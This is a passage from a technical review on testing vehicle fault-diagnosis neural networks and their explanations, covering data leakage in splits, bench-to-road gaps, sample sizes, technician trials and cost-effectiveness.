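| Later parts of the training recordings | 99% | 100% |

On new bearings, the network that reads raw vibration is close to useless and the other network is much better. The leaky tests hide this difference, so an engineer who relied on them could pick the wrong design. The third row matters most for vehicles. Its test recordings were separate measurements, yet the score was as inflated as if they had come from the training recordings. Splitting the data so that no drive appears in both training and test sets is therefore not enough to show that a network works on another car.

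Vieira and colleagues also checked how 18 papers from 2025 split their bearing data into training and test sets. Eight split it at random, nine split it by operating condition, such as load or speed, and one didn't explain its method. None used different bearings for training and testing, and nearly all reported scores above 97%.

The right split depends on what the researchers want to claim. In the table below, a fault campaign is a batch of faults injected with one set-up.

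| Unit kept entirely in training or testing | Claim that the test can support | What the network might still recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Window | Very little about new drives | The drive |
| Drive | It works on new drives with the same bench or car | The car, the driver or the set-up |
| Fault campaign | It works on faults injected on another occasion | The car |
| Vehicle | It works on other cars of that type | Features common to that type |

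A test can also include data from every car both healthy and with several different faults, so that recognizing the car gives no clue to the diagnosis.

The Clausthal group already kept whole recordings separate in two of its August studies of language models. If each fault in the March data appears in at least two drives, the group could retrain the location network with the same separation in about six and a half hours. That would remove most of the doubt about near-copies.

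### From the bench to the road

Even a perfect split of bench data can't show how well a model will work on the road. Abboush and colleagues cite several studies that used real vehicles or engines. In one, the model reached an average F2-score (which gives more weight to catching faults than to avoiding false alarms) of 80% on test drives with known and unknown faults. Models in three others were right 86% of the time on single and simultaneous engine faults, 85% on seven engine faults, and 97% on prototype electric cars. These studies covered different faults and used different models, so their scores don't measure the gap between bench and road. To measure it, researchers would have to inject the same faults on the bench and in a car on a test track, then run one unchanged model on both sets of recordings.

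Healthy cars are also far more common on the road than on the test bench. In the balanced March data, only one class in seven is healthy. Suppose a model catches every fault and wrongly flags 5% of healthy cars. If half the cars in a test are faulty, 95% of the model's alarms are correct. If 1% of the cars on the road are faulty, only 17% are correct, so most of the explanations technicians read will be for false alarms.

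The bench tests omit some kinds of fault and include others only in an easy form. The March network must choose one of seven answers even when a fault was absent from its training data, and any attribution will then explain a wrong answer. Researchers can test for this by leaving one fault out of training and counting how often the system flags recordings of that fault as unfamiliar.

Intermittent faults are hard to detect and label. A loose connector might disturb the pedal signal for a twentieth of a second when the car hits a bump. In a five-second window, that is 1% of the samples, so an error of 0.6 volts changes the average by only 0.006 volts. A summary that includes the largest deviation, as the Clausthal group's July prompts do, might still reveal the fault. In the next window, the connector is still loose but the signal is normal, and researchers have to decide whether to label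 that window healthy or faulty.

The March network was trained on all three pairs of simultaneous faults in its data, so it was never tested on a new combination. A car with 20 possible faults has 190 possible pairs, too many to record each one under many driving conditions. A better test would be to train a network on single faults and some pairs, then test it on the remaining pairs. The July study covers only single faults, and Abboush and colleagues leave simultaneous faults and road data to future work.

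### New cars and new software

The March study used a model of one turbocharged six-cylinder petrol engine, so its results can't show whether the network would work on another engine. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test this kind of transfer in stages, although its networks locate people in mines from a smartphone's magnetic readings. The networks were tested first with a phone that was missing from the training data, then with a new person, and finally with a new phone and a new person 34 months after training.

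A random split had overstated performance by 0.14 when the phone changed and by 0.41 when the person changed, so Platte and colleagues treat it only as an upper limit. They also retrained the same designs many times and judged each by a score that 95% of its training runs exceeded. This rule is sensible for carmakers too, because they install one trained network, not an average of many. One design in the mine study passed easily on its average, but its worst runs scored far worse than guessing.

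A carmaker could add a new driver, a new car, a new model year and a new software version in the same way. Software updates need special attention because they can change what healthy signals look like. If an update makes the throttle open less when the driver presses the pedal lightly, a network that learned the old relation might report a fault in every updated car. Engineers would need to repeat the healthy drives and fault injections with the new software before releasing it. They should also recheck the explanations, because retraining can change which signals a network relies on even if its accuracy stays the same.

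### Data that other researchers could use

Researchers can't compare explanation methods fairly without a shared set of vehicle recordings in which the root cause is known. Published datasets such as EngineFaultDB, which covers car-engine faults, exist, but a fault label alone is not enough to score an explanation. The data also need to show which component or signal the fault began in, when it began and which signals it later disturbed, and to include a matching healthy drive. They should include the faulty signal where the car records it, and identify the car, driver, route and software version so that other researchers can split the data properly.

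The number of different cars matters more than the number of hours recorded. Vieira and colleagues varied the number of different bearings used in training while keeping the total amount of training about the same, and networks trained on more bearings did better on new ones. By the same reasoning, a network would probably learn more from ten drives in each of 20 cars than from 200 drives in one car.

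Most of the faults in a proper test set should be injected, because their cause is certain. But the set also needs real faults from workshops, with proof that the repair worked. For instance, a technician could put the suspect part into a healthy car to see whether the fault moves with it.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a carmaker wants to show that a diagnostic system misses fewer than 1% of faults. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the chance of catching all of $n$ independent faults would be $0.99^n$. To be 95% confident, the carmaker needs this chance to be at most 5%:

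$$0.99^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1$$

To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 1% of faults, a carmaker needs to test it on 299 fault cases without a miss. If the test allows one miss, it needs 473 cases. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 cases with no misses. These numbers apply when the test cases have the same mix of faults as occurs on the road. To make the 1% claim separately for each of 20 fault types, the carmaker would need 299 cases of each, or 5,980 in total.

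The test cases have to be independent, and thousands of windows from a few drives are not independent cases. In recordings from wearable sensors, Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026, *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*) found that a 75% overlap produced almost four times as many windows as no overlap, but less than twice as much information. In simulations with the same overlap, a standard statistical test found a difference between two equally accurate models 16.9% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The figure rose to as much as 72.4% when the claim was about new people. The best result from the Clausthal group's August studies, 13 recordings out of 13, therefore counts as at most 13 cases towards the 299.

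Tests with people need large numbers too. Suppose technicians reject 50% of wrong diagnoses without explanations, and a carmaker wants to know whether explanations raise this to 65%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, each group needs

$$n=\frac{\bigl(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\bigr)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}\approx 170$$

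independent judgements of wrong diagnoses. Here $p_1$ is 0.50, $p_2$ is 0.65 and $\bar p$ is their average. A rise to only 55% would take about 1,565 judgements per group.

The Toronto experiment collected 48 responses per display, two from each of 24 students. If the displays are treated as independent groups, a comparison between two of them has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65%.

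Judgements by the same technician tend to resemble each other, which further increases the number needed. If each technician judges $m$ wrong diagnoses and the correlation between those judgements is $\rho$, the number needed is multiplied by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With ten wrong diagnoses per technician and a correlation of 0.1, a group needs 323 judgements instead of 170, or about 33 technicians. If the tool were wrong in only 10% of cases, each technician would have to work through 100 cases to see ten wrong diagnoses. Researchers would probably use a higher error rate, but technicians who notice it may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

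### A test in three stages

The first stage needs no technicians. Researchers inject faults into cars that were not used to develop the model, check how often the explanation points to the corrupted signal, and run the faithfulness tests described earlier. Somebody outside the development team should hold the recordings, and everyone should agree on the pass mark in advance. Researchers should also compare the explanations for correct diagnoses with those for wrong ones.

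The second stage is a blinded trial with working technicians and real cars. Researchers plant faults, for instance by connecting a resistor between the two pedal outputs to imitate NASA's tin whisker. They randomly assign technicians to groups that get the same diagnoses from the same model. The control group sees only the diagnosis, another group also sees the explanation, and a third could see a confidence figure instead. Technicians will know whether they have an explanation, but they shouldn't know which diagnoses are wrong. Whoever checks the repairs shouldn't know which group a technician was in.

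The wrong diagnoses should be real mistakes by the model, shown with the explanations it produced. They should include cases where the explanation points to a real symptom of a fault elsewhere, since these are probably the hardest to catch. Researchers would record how often technicians accept right diagnoses, reject wrong ones and find the true fault, and how long they take. They could also give another group explanations taken from other cars with the same diagnosis. If those technicians did just as well, the benefit would not come from the details of the explanation.

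Explanations written by language models especially need such a trial. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) examines explanations that are well written but wrong. The researchers assume that these would mislead an operator, but acknowledge that they did not test this. They suggest asking about ten people to pick out the corrupted explanations, which would be a useful pilot but too small to measure a modest effect.

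The third stage is a field trial in ordinary workshops. Assigning whole workshops at random is better than assigning individual cars, because a technician who learns something from an explanation may use it on the next car. The main outcomes would be repeat repairs for the same fault, good parts replaced by mistake, time spent per car and missed faults. The carmaker would have to test the parts workshops send back to count how many were good. It would also need records from other workshops to count repeat repairs, since unhappy customers may not return.

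Such a trial would have to be large. If 10% of cars normally come back with the same fault, detecting a fall to 8% would take about 3,200 cars per group, and more if the same technicians repair many of them. A large carmaker's workshops probably handle that many cars quickly, so the main difficulty is recording the outcomes.

No published field trial appears to have tested explained diagnoses for vehicles. The closest example is the circuit-board experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance*, which had the kind of control group a workshop trial needs. But the workers judged a prepared set of images, so the results can't show whether fewer faulty products reached customers.

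### When an explanation is worth its cost

Explanations could be worth paying for even if the model that provides them is less accurate. Hughes, Perinpanayagam and Ball (2025), in *Cost-Efficiency and Cost-Effectiveness of XAI in Predictive Maintenance*, work out when this is the case. They start from the condition that preventive maintenance saves money only if

$$\frac{m}{f}<\text{precision}$$

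Here $m$ is the cost of the maintenance, $f$ is the cost of the failure it prevents, and precision is the share of alarms that are right. If the maintenance costs €400 and the failure costs €1,000, more than 40% of the alarms have to be right.

Hughes and colleagues apply this to one of the faults in EngineFaultDB. A neural network had a precision of 99.9%, while a simpler, readable model had 64.7%. The readable model sends about 1.55 cars for repair for every real fault it finds. They calculate that it would match the neural network on cost if its explanations made each repair 35.3% cheaper.

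That is a large saving to require, but the calculation assumes that every false alarm leads to a full repair. Hughes and colleagues also give a version in which a technician inspects the car first. If an inspection costs a fifth as much as a repair, the explanations need to save only about 10%.

Another example, with simulated data, compares a more accurate black-box model with a less accurate explainable one. When maintenance costs half as much as a failure, explanations must cut maintenance costs by 37% for the two models to be equally good value. When maintenance costs less than 22% as much as a failure, no saving is large enough, because the failures that the explainable model misses cost too much. A carmaker should therefore usually choose the more accurate model for a fault that can cause a crash.

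Adding attributions to an existing network is different because the diagnosis stays the same. The explanation then only has to save more than it costs to compute and read. If a technician takes three minutes per car to read it, saving an hour on one car in 20 makes up for the reading time, provided the explanation doesn't waste time on the others.

Hughes and colleagues assume the savings without measuring them. They represent the effect of an explanation by a factor $\alpha$, the cost of maintenance with the explanation divided by the cost without it. They consider only values up to 1, where the explanation saves money or makes no difference. But if an explanation leads a technician to replace a working throttle when the pedal sensor is faulty, $\alpha$ for that repair is greater than 1. A field trial could measure the average $\alpha$ by comparing the cost per repair in workshops with and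 without explanations.
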